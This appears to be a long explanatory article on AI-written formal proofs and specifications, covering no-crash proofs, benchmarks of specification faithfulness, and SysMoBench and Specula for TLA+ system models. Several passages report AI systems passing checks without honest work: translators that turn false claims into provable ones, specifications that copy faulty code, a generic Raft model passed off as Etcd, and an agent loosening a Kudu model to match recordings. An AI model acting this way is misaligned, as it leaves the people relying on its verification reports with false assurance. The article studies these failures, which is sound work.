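Suppose, for illustration, that people need 1,000 hours to review the shared definitions and one hour to look at each fuzz test. For 239 tests, the total is 1,239 hours, or about five per test. If each program also needed its own specification, which took another 40 hours to review, the total would be 10,799 hours, or about 45 per test.

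A mistake in a shared definition can undermine all 239 proofs at once. For example, if the model gave an instruction the wrong effect, every theorem about a program that uses that instruction would be in doubt. But because many proofs depend on a shared definition, careful review and testing may be more worthwhile for it than for a single program's specification.

The same project included a proof of functional correctness, the more demanding kind of proof, in which the theorem specifies what a program must compute. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the zlib format. For lean-zip, agreement with the published format was tested rather than proved.

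To state such a theorem, somebody has to translate the standard's English into logic. RFC 1950 requires the first two bytes of a file, read as one number, to be a multiple of 31. A common pair is 78 9C in hexadecimal, which is 30,876, or 31 × 996. Four bits of the header identify the compression method, and two others record the compression level, which a decompressor may ignore. The file ends with a checksum made from two running sums modulo 65,521. The standard refers to RFC 1951 for the far more complicated format of the compressed data.

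Each of these rules needs a formal counterpart, and a reviewer has to compare the two. An error in the formal version is easy to make and may go unnoticed if the program contains the same error. The specification can be reused for other zlib programs, but not for programs that handle XML or images. Zlib at least has a careful written standard, while many programs have only a manual, some tests and the expectations of their users.

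Python, for example, has no precise written definition, as Andrews and Zhang (2026) point out in *Formalizing CPython*. In practice, the language is whatever CPython, the standard interpreter, does. Andrews and Zhang had Opus 5.5 copy the interpreter's functions line by line into Lean, test each copy on tens of thousands of inputs and then prove theorems about it. By November they had 613,318 lines of Lean, covering 16% of CPython. The work led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of which described faults that ordinary Python code could use to crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. Because a line-by-line copy includes CPython's bugs, people still have to decide what CPython should do.

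Anthropic's project took a different approach to Python. OpenNET describes an interpreter for part of the language, which the AI wrote in Rust and proved to match a formal account of CPython's behaviour, using a verification tool called Verus. More than 1.7 million randomly generated Python programs then ran on both the new interpreter and CPython. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 differences were all due to known special cases. Only this comparison can show whether the formal account is faithful to CPython, because the proof covers only the match between the new interpreter and that account.

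A Google DeepMind project published on 10 November gives an idea of how much people have to review when the properties are specific to one program. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) presents proofs about the security guarantees of libsignal, the reference code for the encrypted messaging protocol Signal. One such guarantee is that messages stay secret even if an attacker later steals the keys. As in Anthropic's project, the proofs are about machine code, here for the 64-bit ARM processors found in most phones.

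AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof for this result. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that the checker cannot verify. People guided the agent that wrote the specifications, but the agents that wrote the proofs worked on their own. 26,000 lines is a lot to trust for one library, although the processor rules can be reused. The result is also much more informative than a proof that the library doesn't crash, since a messaging program can run without crashing and still send secrets to the wrong person.

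### What the guarantee leaves out

Before relying on one of the 239 theorems, an engineer has to check whether its assumptions match how the program will run. The theorems assume a single thread, so the program does one thing at a time. Many applications call a library from several threads at once, which can cause errors that never occur in a single thread. The theorems also assume a fixed amount of memory. On a device with less, a request for memory might fail, and the program would then run error-handling code that it never reached in the model.

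The small number of entry points also limits what the proofs cover. There are fewer than two per library on average, while a large library may offer hundreds of functions. The theorem does not cover a function that no fuzz test calls, or one that the test calls only with harmless settings. Unproven code can expose serious gaps, as in lean-zip, where both bugs could be triggered through the archive parser, about which nobody had proved any theorems.

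Outsiders can check only part of the work. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, some trusted components that were not public before, and the specifications of programs for which Claude found no proof. It has invited others to verify the material. Anyone with Rocq can recheck the published proofs, and outsiders could also try to prove the remaining theorems. The published set doesn't include proofs for libraries that Claude had to repair, possibly because releasing them would draw attention to bugs that many users haven't fixed yet.

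Few people run these libraries on RISC-V. Most use x86 or ARM processors, and their programs usually load a shared copy of glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. The project's RISC-V binaries instead contain a smaller C library called musl. A proof for RISC-V is still good evidence about the x86 version, because many bugs come from the source code and would appear on any processor. But it does not prove that the x86 version does not crash, because the instructions are different and some libraries use separate, hand-optimised code for each type of processor.

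The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 have started to close this gap. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) uses the function strcmp, which compares two pieces of text, to show how much harder x86 is. In musl on RISC-V, strcmp has 14 instructions, including four branches. The version that glibc selects for the processor in Leip's project has 316, including 45 jumps. A plain C program with glibc also executes about ten times as many different instructions before its own code begins.

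The team began in mid-September. By 30 October it had a model of x86 and Linux in Lean and a proof about complete runs of one program that contains glibc. The proof shows that every run that reaches the program's own code ends in a specified way. It does not rule out a crash during glibc's start-up, and it assumes that the program runs on a particular processor and that Linux never refuses certain memory requests. Six weeks is a short time for this, but the team has not yet shown that the method works for a hundred libraries.

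Keles, who is optimistic about formal verification in general, welcomes proofs about binaries but thinks they solve only a small part of the problem, because the models of the processor and of Linux still need their own validation. Tolmach and Klaus likewise see specification and modelling as the new bottleneck.

Keles also wants people to stop describing software as "formally verified" without saying which properties the proof covers. Readers could once assume that the properties were worthwhile, because a proof took years and other experts examined it closely. Even so, users found bugs in seL4 and CompCert, which both went through that process. Models can now produce millions of lines of proof, too many for experts to examine each theorem. Keles credits Anthropic and Google DeepMind with stating the limits of their proofs and what they assume without proof.

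## Experiments on whether machine-written specifications say what was asked

Anthropic's no-crash theorems came from existing fuzz tests, so no model had to decide what each program should do. Most other claims about code need their own specifications, and language models now write many of them. Several research groups have measured how often these specifications differ in meaning from what the person asked for. The results vary widely with the model and the task, and the AI judges that could catch the errors also make many mistakes.

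### Three specifications of a sorting function

Suppose someone asks for a function that sorts a non-empty list of distinct numbers. A specification for it has two parts. The precondition describes the inputs that the function must handle, and the postcondition describes the outputs it may return for them. Here are three candidates, in which "in" is the input list and "out" is the output list:

```
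Weak
  precondition:   in is not empty, and in[i] ≠ in[j] whenever i ≠ j
  postcondition:  out[i] ≤ out[j] whenever i < j

Faithful
  precondition:   as in Weak
  postcondition:  out[i] ≤ out[j] whenever i < j,
                  and out is a rearrangement of in

Vacuous
  precondition:   in is not empty, and in[i] ≠ in[j] for all i and j
  postcondition:  as in Faithful
```

The author of Vacuous forgot the words "whenever i ≠ j". If i and j are the same position, the precondition requires a number to differ from itself, so no list satisfies it. The postcondition then never applies, and every program meets the specification. The table shows which of four programs each specification accepts:

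| Program | Weak | Faithful | Vacuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts the list correctly | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Returns an empty list | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| Returns a zero for each number | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| Returns the list unchanged | rejects | rejects | accepts |

Wherever the table has "accepts", a valid proof exists that a proof checker would approve. The correct program passes all three specifications, so only the wrong programs reveal which specification is faithful. The round-trip theorem about lean-zip is weak in the same way, since a compressor that changes nothing satisfies it.

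### Testing a specification with right and wrong examples

Researchers therefore test specifications much as programmers test code, using examples with known answers. For the input [3, 1, 2], the right output is [1, 2, 3]. Altering that output gives wrong ones, such as [], [1, 2], [3, 1, 2] and [1, 2, 4]. Weak rejects only one of these four, the unsorted output [3, 1, 2], while Faithful rejects them all. Vacuous fails before any output is checked, because its precondition excludes the valid input [3, 1, 2].

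A specification can also be too strong, so a thorough test needs four kinds of example: valid inputs, invalid inputs, right outputs and wrong outputs. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, illustrate this with a function that searches a sorted list for a number k and returns the first position where k occurs, or −1 if it doesn't occur. Each kind of example exposes a different faulty specification:

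- The valid input 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 exposes a precondition that requires each number to be larger than the one before.
- The invalid input 3, 2, 3 exposes a precondition that checks the list's length but not its order.
- The right output −1, for a number that isn't in the list, exposes a postcondition that allows only real positions.
- The wrong output 3, when k is 20 and the list is 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, exposes a postcondition that accepts any position of k. Counting from 0, the first 20 is at position 1.

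(The literature uses confusing terms for this. Agarwal and colleagues call a specification "sound" if it accepts nothing wrong. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls it "sound" if it rejects nothing right.)

Wrong examples are the hardest to find, because they should resemble mistakes that people and models make. Agarwal and colleagues took theirs from Codeforces, a programming-contest site where participants can try to break each other's solutions with difficult inputs. Inputs that the site ruled invalid became examples of invalid inputs, and the outputs of programs that failed on valid inputs became examples of wrong outputs. Other researchers make small changes to a correct program and collect the outputs that differ from the original's.

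A computer can't always check an example against a specification by running code, because specifications can contain phrases such as "for all i and j". Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, had a language model try to prove in Rocq that a specification accepts each correct example. They used 164 short Python tasks with about 756 correct examples per task. Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote the best specifications, which passed on 46 tasks (28%).

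Even specifications written by experts passed on only 50 tasks when the same model was the prover. Most of the failures must be due to the prover, so the score is a poor measure of how good the model's specifications were. Yang and colleagues point out that a successful proof is reliable evidence, while a failed one may mean either that the specification is wrong or that the prover wasn't good enough.

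Testing with wrong examples eliminated none of the specifications in this study that had passed the right ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that specifications that pass many right examples are usually precise. But their procedure could have missed weak specifications, because it didn't try to prove that a wrong example was acceptable unless the model had first judged it acceptable.

### Specifications written from a description

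Agarwal and colleagues avoided the prover problem by extending Verus, the verification tool for Rust, to turn most specifications into executable code. They gave six models 581 contest problems, each with an English description and the input and output types. The models could run Verus and test their drafts on three correct examples. A finished specification had to pass all the hidden examples, on average 80 valid inputs, 21 invalid inputs, 78 correct outputs and 55 incorrect outputs.

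Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Three open-weight models, which anyone can run, scored between 21.5% and 25.5%, in large part because many of their specifications didn't compile. All these models now have newer versions, so the scores are better evidence of the kinds of errors models make than of their current ability.

GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6% instead of 57.8% if the tests had left out invalid inputs and wrong outputs. About a fifth of its specifications therefore accepted everything they should have, but also at least one invalid input or wrong output. A developer who tried such a specification only on correct behaviour would not notice the problem.

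The errors mostly didn't come from misunderstanding the problem. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex could solve, in Python, 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a wrong specification. Specifying a right answer is evidently a different skill from computing one. The specification for the search problem has to state that no earlier position contains k, but a program can scan from the left and stop at the first match without ever stating this.

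GPT-5.3-Codex also judged its own specifications. It approved 49 (25.7%) of the 191 that compiled but failed a hidden example. Even if it also approved all of the roughly 336 correct specifications it had written, 49 of about 385 approvals would be wrong, so its precision was at most about 87%. Someone relying on such a judge would not know which approvals were wrong, while a failed example shows what the specification gets wrong.

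### Does the specification copy a fault in the code?

In everyday development, code often exists before its specification. A model that sees both the requirement and the code may then describe what the code does instead of what it should do. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested this in October with 1,403 C programs that people had written for 500 contest problems. Of these programs, 500 were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. Three models received the requirement and one program, with no hint about whether the program was correct, and wrote a specification that the analyser Frama-C then tried to prove.

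One problem shows how a specification can copy the code. The task is to count the cells in a rhombus that begins as a single cell and gains all neighbouring cells at each step, giving sizes 1, 5, 13 and so on. A correct program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only this code, it used the same formula as the postcondition, and Frama-C proved it immediately. When GPT-5.5 was also given the requirement, it defined the size step by step, as the requirement does. That specification is closer to the problem statement, but proving it takes an induction that Frama-C could not complete.

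If the program had contained the wrong formula 2n(n + 1) + 1, a postcondition copied from the code would still have passed. Specifications that repeat the code are easier to prove but less informative because they match the code even when it is wrong. On the 500 correct programs, Frama-C proved 36.6% of GPT-5.5's specifications when the model was given only the code, and 25.2% when it was also given the requirement.

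For a faulty program, a faithful specification should make the proof fail. To find out whether failures happened for the right reason, Wang and colleagues turned the specifications into checks that run with the program and tried them on up to 40 test cases each. These are the results for the 903 faulty programs:

| Outcome | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program rejected, specification faithful | 222 | 235 | 219 |
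| Program rejected, specification wrong | 103 | 156 | 109 |
| Program rejected, specification unclassified | 82 | 303 | 116 |
| Program accepted | 83 | 33 | 69 |
| Specification not valid in Frama-C's language | 413 | 176 | 390 |

Only about a quarter of the faulty programs received a clearly faithful specification. The models accepted faulty programs in only 185 of 2,709 attempts, mainly because most proofs failed, for various reasons.

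Wang and colleagues attribute 111 of the 185 false approvals to specifications that copied the fault and 74 to specifications that were too weak. They divided them with an automatic rule that looks for specifications that fail when the faulty program runs. This rule is doubtful, because a specification that copied the fault exactly would never fail. People also classified 150 specifications by hand, which is better evidence, and found 48 that copied the fault and 27 that were too weak. Copying therefore seems to be the more common cause of false approvals, although it happens in a small share of all attempts.

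If half of 1,000 programs were correct, then at the rates for GPT-5.5, Frama-C would approve 126 correct programs and about 18 faulty ones, for a precision of about 87% and a recall of 25%. People would still have to examine the other 856 programs.

A method without any formal proof did better. In HoarePrompt, a model works through the code and describes in English what is true at each point, and then gives a verdict. On a subset of the programs, GPT-5.5 with HoarePrompt accepted 87.5% of the correct ones and 6.4% of the faulty ones, so in the same batch of 1,000 it would approve 438 correct programs and 32 faulty ones, for a precision of 93%. (The paper makes the formal method look worse still. It counts a faulty program against the method unless the specification was clearly faithful, even when Frama-C rejected the program.)

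The researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning, which probably lowered the scores. Frama-C also had to find each proof by itself within 30 seconds, using only the specification and any hints the model wrote. An agent that writes long proofs, like those in the no-crash project, would prove more specifications, which would raise the recall. But it would also prove more of the specifications that copy a fault, so the precision might not improve.

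### Lean statements that compile but mean something else

Mathematicians have the same problem when they translate textbook theorems into Lean. The compiler checks that a statement is well formed, but it can't check whether the statement matches the textbook. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on GPT-5.2 translate 227 university-level statements. The agent produced a translation that compiled for 87.2% of them, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful.

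People then reviewed all 67 translations that compiled but that the judges rejected, and confirmed that 54 were wrong. The judges' approvals were more reliable. People checked 116 approved translations, most of them from the same agent, and found that 111 were faithful.

Some of the errors are hard to spot. One textbook problem is to prove that a non-empty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it contains the product of any two members and the inverse of each member. The Lean version compiled and looks like a literal translation, but it is false because Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. The set that contains only the zero matrix therefore meets all the conditions without containing the identity. One of the three people who reviewed the Lean version gave it 10 out of 10.

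When the agent was given the compiler's error messages, more of its statements compiled, but a larger share of those had the wrong meaning. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 statements that compiled, and the judges rejected nine of them. With error messages it produced 203, and the judges rejected 76. The number of accepted statements rose from 45 to 127, so the feedback helped overall. But the agent can also resolve a compiler error by changing what the statement means.

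Newer models do much better. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 produced statements that compiled for about 95% of the textbook theorems, and GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83.3% for each. Two newer models reviewed the 54 rejections and found only four real translation errors. In most of the other cases, the judge had objected to unusual but equivalent wording, or the textbook statement was itself defective. The judge once gave two identical translations scores of 10 and 2. In a trial on translations that people had already checked, the review missed about one error in six. Opus 5.5, one of the reviewers, was also reviewing some of its own work.

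Zhang and colleagues explain the change with a formula. Let e be the share of translations that are unfaithful, m the share of unfaithful ones that the judge accepts, and f the share of faithful ones that it rejects. Then the share of rejections that are real errors is

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f).

Suppose m and f are both 10%. If 30% of the translations are unfaithful, 79% of the judge's rejections are correct. If only 1% are unfaithful, 8% of the same judge's rejections are correct, and the share of errors among the translations it accepts falls from 4.5% to about 0.1%. As models improve, a judge's approvals therefore become more trustworthy, but people who investigate its rejections spend a larger share of their time on false alarms.

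### False statements that become provable

Nearly all the textbook statements in the study of Lean translation were true. An AI assistant's claim about code may be false, and a faithful translation of a false claim must also be false. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether translators preserve errors. The researchers took 12,784 correct steps from solutions to mathematics problems and had a model alter each one slightly to make it invalid. Eight systems translated both versions into Lean, and a prover tried to prove or refute the results. If the prover proved the translation of an invalid step, the translator had silently corrected the error.

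In one example, an invalid step assumes that 3^x = 5 and contains the number 51 where the correct version has 45. When Kimina, a model trained for this kind of translation, translated the invalid step, it declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so any conclusion follows from the assumption, as with the Vacuous specification of sorting. When Kimina translated the correct version, it rightly declared x to be a real number.

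All four specialised translators often corrected errors in this way. Goedel did so most often on the harder problems, though it was also the best of the four at translating correct steps. Cornish and colleagues think this happens because training rewards provable statements. Four general models, including Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, corrected errors much less often. The method can't detect every unfaithful translation, so the true error rates may be higher than measured.

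This kind of error would be especially harmful in checking code claims. Suppose an assistant claims that the original read_at function never reads outside its buffer, which is false because the index can be negative. A translator might add the precondition 0 ≤ index, which makes the translated claim true and easy to prove. The person who asked would then see a false claim approved. They could find the mistake only by noticing the extra precondition and knowing that callers don't guarantee it.

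### Tracing each clause to a requirement

One remedy is to link each part of a specification to the part of the request it expresses. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriSpecGen, a system that first splits the request into single requirements. For a function that finds the most frequent element of a list, these might be that the list isn't empty, no other element occurs more often than the one returned, and a certain rule decides ties. The system then writes right and wrong examples for each requirement and records which requirement each example tests.

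In the list [1, 2], both numbers occur once, so the rule for ties determines the answer. A first draft of the specification accepted the answer 2, which that rule excludes. The failed example belonged to the requirement about ties, so the model received both and had to repair only the matching clause. Once all examples pass, another step searches for new examples that break the specification.

On the specification task of the benchmark Verina, this raised the score of Opus 4.5 from 59.0% to 86.6%. Simpler methods helped less:

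| Method | Opus 4.5 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 59.0% | 29.3% |
| The model judges and revises its own draft | 72.2% | 27.0% |
| Revision after failed examples, without tracing | 73.8% | 20.9% |
| VeriSpecGen without the search for new examples | 81.0% | 48.9% |
| VeriSpecGen | 86.6% | 50.3% |

For the smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, revising without tracing was worse than not revising. Apparently the model could not identify which part of the specification had caused a failure, and damaged correct parts.

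VeriSpecGen needs the right output for each example, and in this experiment it got the outputs from a program that a model had written. If the model misunderstood the request, the examples will contain the same misunderstanding, and the specification may pass all of them and still be wrong. The benchmark's hidden tests guard against this in the reported scores, but a user's request comes with no hidden tests.

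Wang and colleagues tried a related remedy for the copying problem. The model first drafted the specification from the requirement alone, and saw the code only when adding the details needed for a proof. It then revised the draft after failed proofs, while a judge decided when to stop. Across the three models, this raised the share of faulty programs with a clearly faithful specification from 25% to 29%.

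### Translating the specification back into English

Another remedy is to translate the specification back into plain English. A judge that reads "sort a list" before a formal specification is biased toward finding sorting in it and may overlook an omission. To prevent this, *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two models. One is given only the specification and translates it. The other compares the translation with the original request.

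For example, one request was for a function that removes the front element of an array, but the postcondition required the result to equal `a[0..a.Length - 1]`. The first model described this as all elements except the last. Even someone who can't read the formal language can easily see the mistake by comparing that description with the request.

To test the method, Amster and colleagues assembled 3,234 pairs of a request and a formal statement in Dafny, Lean, Isabelle (another proof assistant) or Rocq, each labeled faithful or unfaithful. About a third of the pairs contain edits that don't change the meaning, because in such collections the faithful statements are usually originals and the unfaithful ones edited, so a judge could do well just by noticing edits. All 182 unfaithful Dafny specifications come with code that passes verification, so the verifier alone would have caught none of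 them.

The score is the average of two shares, the faithful pairs that the method accepts and the unfaithful ones that it rejects. Haiku 4.5 wrote the English descriptions, and Sonnet 4.6 was the judge in every row:

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge sees the request and the formal statement | 79.7% | 81.5% | 79.6% | 84.0% |
| Same, with a list of harmless edits and typical errors | 83.2% | 85.3% | 83.0% | 88.9% |
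| claimcheck | 87.9% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 93.1% |

Claimcheck scored 8.2 to 9.8 points higher than the simple judge, and about half of that gain came from the list, which claimcheck also uses. Compared with the judge that had the list, claimcheck mainly reduced false alarms. It also rejected slightly more of the unfaithful specifications in Dafny (94.5% versus 92.3%), but fewer in Lean (88.4% versus 95.9%). In Lean, the judge with the list is therefore the better choice for someone who worries more about wrong approvals than about extra work.

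When the first model could see the request, the share of unfaithful statements that the method rejected fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points, presumably because the descriptions had started to echo the request.

The method adds little when the judge is a better model. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 91.4% and 94.8% with a single look at both texts, and between 92.2% and 95.6% with the list. Adding the back-translation changed this by less than one point in any language. In this comparison, the judge could also see the formal statement. The benefit of back-translation may therefore shrink as models improve, unless people rather than models read the English descriptions, which Amster and colleagues didn't test.

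### Requests with more than one meaning

These remedies assume that the request has a definite meaning. Lahiri gives the example "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or removing every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. Either reading can be specified precisely. Back-translation and testing cannot show which one the user meant, because the words allow both.

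Faithful translation from ordinary language into formal statements also has a theoretical limit. In October 2026, Bastounis and colleagues proved that the task is, in general, harder than the halting problem, meaning that even a machine that could instantly determine whether any given program stops could not do it in every case.

A simple example makes such a result less surprising. A request can refer to existing software, as in "the new function must behave like the old one". Suppose a model translates this into a specification that describes the behaviour of some other program. Judging whether the translation is faithful means deciding whether the old function and that program behave the same on every input, and this problem, too, is harder than the halting problem in general.

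Therefore, no translator can be guaranteed to handle every possible request correctly, and a translator should ask the user about an ambiguous request instead of guessing. But this theorem, like Turing's, doesn't rule out success in individual cases. A model can still translate a particular sentence correctly, and a person can read and approve the translation. The person also has information the sentence lacks, because they know what they meant. If they approve "each number in the output occurs exactly once in the input", they have settled the ambiguity about duplicates, and the proof checker then uses that meaning.

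### Is a specification easier to read than the code?

Approval by a person saves work only if confirming the specification takes less effort than confirming the code. This is clearly true when a short statement covers a large program, as with a compression library or a guarantee that a program never crashes. For small functions it may be false. One of the tasks in the study by Yang and colleagues is to sort the numbers at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on, and leave the others in place. In Python, one line does this:

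```python
numbers[::3] = sorted(numbers[::3])
```

The experts' specification takes 14 lines. It requires that the output is a rearrangement of the input, that the numbers at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on are in order, and that the numbers at all other positions are unchanged. Most programmers would find the Python line easier to confirm.

Experts also overlook mistakes in short specifications. Lahiri describes a specification for a function that finds the elements two arrays have in common. It requires every element of the result to be in both arrays and forbids duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it. An automatic test with altered outputs revealed the problem, and replacing "if" with "if and only if" fixed it. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, pairs of human reviewers agreed on only 70% to 75% of the 69 rejected translations they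 had all examined. These cases were difficult, but difficult cases are also where a person's judgment matters most.

Examples are easier to judge than formulas. In a system called TiCoder, a model writes several candidate programs and looks for inputs for which their outputs differ. The user then sees a possible output and says whether it is correct. If the request is to find the elements that two lists share, the user might see [2, 2] as the output for [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3]. Answering "no" makes clear that the result should contain no duplicates, and the system discards the programs that return them.

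Lahiri reports a study in which 15 professional developers judged whether AI-written code was correct. With TiCoder, they were right 84% of the time, compared with 40% without it, and found the work less demanding. This is the best evidence from users so far, but the group was small and the benchmark tasks were short. Because the developers approved individual examples, the study doesn't show whether people can confirm a specification that covers all inputs.

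A postcondition covers more than an example, and even an incomplete one can be useful. In early work from 2024, also described by Lahiri, models such as GPT-4 wrote postconditions for code in Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from large Java projects. The postconditions caught one in eight of the bugs. Current models would probably catch more. A developer can add such conditions to a program as run-time checks without proving anything, and each one is short enough to read. But because the postconditions missed most of the bugs, passing these checks was weak evidence that the code was correct.

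None of these experiments compared how long people take to confirm a specification with how long they take to confirm the code it describes. Which takes less time also depends on how often the code changes. If a specification takes 30 minutes to confirm and each version of the code takes 10, confirming the specification takes less time overall from the fourth version on, provided that the agent can produce a new proof each time without help. Specifications are therefore more likely to save time on code that agents rewrite often, for instance to make it faster. The advantage disappears if the requirement changes as often as the code, because somebody then has to confirm a new specification each time.

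## SysMoBench: whether a machine-written model matches the program

Even with a faithful specification, a proof doesn't apply to a program if the formal model it uses behaves differently from the program. lean-zip avoided this problem because Claude wrote the library in Lean, and Anthropic's no-crash project largely avoided it by reasoning about compiled instructions. For a database that runs on many servers, engineers usually write a much simpler model by hand, which can take months. SysMoBench, a benchmark first published in 2025, tests whether language models can write these formal models. The formal models they wrote usually had valid syntax, but many described a textbook system instead of the real one.

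### What a model of a running system contains

A replicated database keeps the same data on several servers so the database survives if one fails. An engineer can model it in TLA+, a language for describing how systems change step by step. The engineer chooses variables, such as each server's log of changes, and sets their starting values. The engineer then defines actions, each of which changes the variables in a single step, and invariants, which are conditions that must be true in every state the system can reach. A program called TLC explores those states and reports any that break an invariant.

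The simplest system in SysMoBench is a spinlock, which makes a thread keep trying until the lock is free. A model for two threads, written here in English instead of TLA+, could be:

```
variables:   the lock is free or taken;
             each thread is idle, waiting or holding
start:       the lock is free and both threads are idle
request(t):  if t is idle, it becomes waiting
acquire(t):  if t is waiting and the lock is free,
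             t becomes holding and the lock becomes taken
release(t):  if t is holding, it becomes idle and the lock becomes free
invariant:   at most one thread is holding
```

The variables have 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 combinations of values, and the actions can reach eight of them. None of those eight has both threads holding the lock, so the invariant is true.

The model treats "acquire" as one step, which is right for the spinlock in SysMoBench because its code tests and sets the lock in a single operation. If the code read the lock first and set it in a separate step, both threads could find it free and take it. The model above would not show that bug, so whoever writes the model has to know which operations the program completes in one step.

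An assistant that explains a codebase makes similar choices informally. When asked whether a database can lose a confirmed entry, it reads the code, leaves out what seems irrelevant and reasons in English about the simplified version. The Google study did not test whether such simplified descriptions match the code. A TLA+ model is the same kind of description, written in a form that software can compare with real runs.

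### How SysMoBench scores a model

*SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) covers eleven systems of 175 to 5,360 lines of code. Four are parts of the Asterinas operating system, including its spinlock. Others include the code that keeps copies consistent in the data stores Etcd and Redis, and the code that servers in ZooKeeper, a coordination service, use to elect a leader. The selection is narrow. A blog review, also titled *SysMoBench* (2026), points out that five of the seven distributed systems are essentially variations on the same problem, getting servers to agree.

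The AI receives a system's source code and a list of the operations to model. The benchmark then scores the result in four stages:

- Syntax: is the model valid TLA+?
- Runtime: what share of its actions can TLC execute without an error?
- Conformance: what share of the real program's recorded actions does the model reproduce?
- Invariants: what share of the properties that the researchers expect of the system are true in the model?

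To measure conformance, the researchers add logging statements to the real code, run it and record its state before and after each action. The current version of the benchmark splits the recording into single steps. For the spinlock, one step might begin with the lock free and thread 1 waiting, and end with thread 1 holding the lock. TLC tests whether the model's "acquire" action can lead from the first state to the second. Each action gets its own score, which makes errors easier to locate.

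This comparison covers only code that ran during the recording. In one run, the program never used one of a lock's operations, so the benchmark couldn't score that operation. The recordings also simplify the data. They may reduce a server's log to its length and one fact about its last entry, which is too little to test an action that depends on an entry in the middle.

### Nearly perfect syntax, less than half the behaviour

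In the first experiments, four language models from 2025 did well on the spinlock but badly on Etcd. Only Claude Sonnet 4 wrote an Etcd model that reached the conformance stage, where it scored 7.69%. When Claude translated the code statement by statement, the score rose to 15.38%.

The team reported on eleven newer AI models in a 2026 article for SIGOPS, a professional group for operating-systems researchers. Most scored close to 100% on syntax and between 30% and 92% at runtime. Average scores were about 46% for conformance and 41% for invariants. The AI models did well on simple locks, but on complex distributed systems, those whose TLA+ ran at all scored between 10% and 50% on conformance and invariants.

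The team became interested in the gap between model and program while working with Etcd, whose servers use Raft, a published protocol for agreeing on a sequence of changes. Claude wrote a polished specification of Etcd's implementation that passed the syntax check and ran in TLC. The researchers then noticed that it was the specification from the Raft paper's appendix, with very little specific to Etcd. A proof about that specification would show that the published protocol works, but not that Etcd follows it.

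Real systems sometimes depart from a protocol on purpose. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of MongoDB, whose replication follows Raft. To save time, users can configure MongoDB to report an entry as committed once most servers have it in memory, before those servers write it to disk. An assistant that answered from the Raft paper would wrongly say that every committed entry is already on disk.

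In the ZooKeeper case, Claude Sonnet used the wrong data structure. Each ZooKeeper server keeps a map with one vote per sender, and a new vote replaces the sender's old one. The model it wrote used a set and added each new vote without removing the old one. Suppose three of five servers vote for candidate A, then one of them switches to candidate B. The real program counts two votes for A, but a count over the set could still find three, which is a majority.

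The same model also ruled out a sequence that the real code goes through in every election, according to the SIGOPS article. When a ZooKeeper server in election round 1 receives a message from round 2, it moves to round 2 and then processes the message. In Claude's model, a server could process a message only if the message's round was no later than the server's own, so it could never process this one.

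A model that allows behaviour the program can't produce can cause false alarms, such as an election won with an outdated vote. A model that excludes real behaviour is worse for anyone who wants to rely on a clean result, because TLC never visits the states it leaves out and so can miss bugs that occur there.

### An agent that repairs its model

Agents that can run tools and correct their work do much better than a language model that only writes text. Several of the researchers behind SysMoBench built Specula, in which coding agents write a TLA+ model, record runs of the real program and repair the model until it matches them. They compared it with ordinary agents on five systems, including MongoDB:

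| Agent | Runtime | Conformance | Invariants | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 79% | 70% | 84% | 2 |
| Same, with the standard TLA+ tools | 82% | 75% | 82% | 3 |
| Specula with Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 62 |
| Specula with Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 90% | 90% | 10 |
| Specula with Haiku 4.5 | 56% | 51% | 17% | 0 |

The 46% average therefore no longer reflects what AI can do with a good set-up. But the perfect score means only that the model reproduced the recorded runs and satisfied the chosen invariants.

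An agent can make a model match the recordings by letting it do things the program can't. For example, if the model lets a server vote for any candidate at any time, it will reproduce every recorded vote, but it will also allow votes that the program's rules forbid. In a model of the database Kudu, an agent let each incoming message overwrite the end of a server's log. This matched the recordings but would also have let a delayed message delete a committed entry. The real program deletes entries only if they conflict with the message. Specula caught the error because the altered model broke an invariant. If nobody had written that invariant, the error could have remained.

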